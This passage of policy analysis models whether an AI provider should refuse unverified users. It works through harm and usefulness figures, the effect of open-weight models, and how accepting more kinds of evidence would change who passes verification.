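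Whether the provider should refuse unverified users depends on H. If H is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.001, so the provider should answer everyone before the check and refuse unverified users after it. Refusing them prevents 475,000 units of harm, which outweighs the 199,900 units of usefulness that honest users lose, but that loss falls entirely on people who can't be verified. If H is 300, refusing them prevents only 142,500 units of harm and honest users lose just as much, so the provider should answer everyone rather than restrict access by tier.

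The same is true when an open-weight model offers attackers nearly the same help. Refusing the 475 attackers who fail the check then prevents very little harm, because they can download that model. Honest users can download it too, but a small laboratory may not have the computers or staff to run it. Providers therefore have a reason to review old restrictions whenever open-weight models catch up, and to stop requiring verification for answers that no longer need it.

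Accepting more kinds of evidence would reduce the burden on people who don't belong to a recognised institution. Suppose that publication records and grant numbers raised the share of honest users who pass from 80% to 95%, and that no more attackers got through. Another 149,925 honest people in every million users would get answers. The remaining 49,975 would look more suspicious, because p among the unverified would rise to almost 1%. Some of them would be students, hobbyists and researchers at institutions that no provider recognises.
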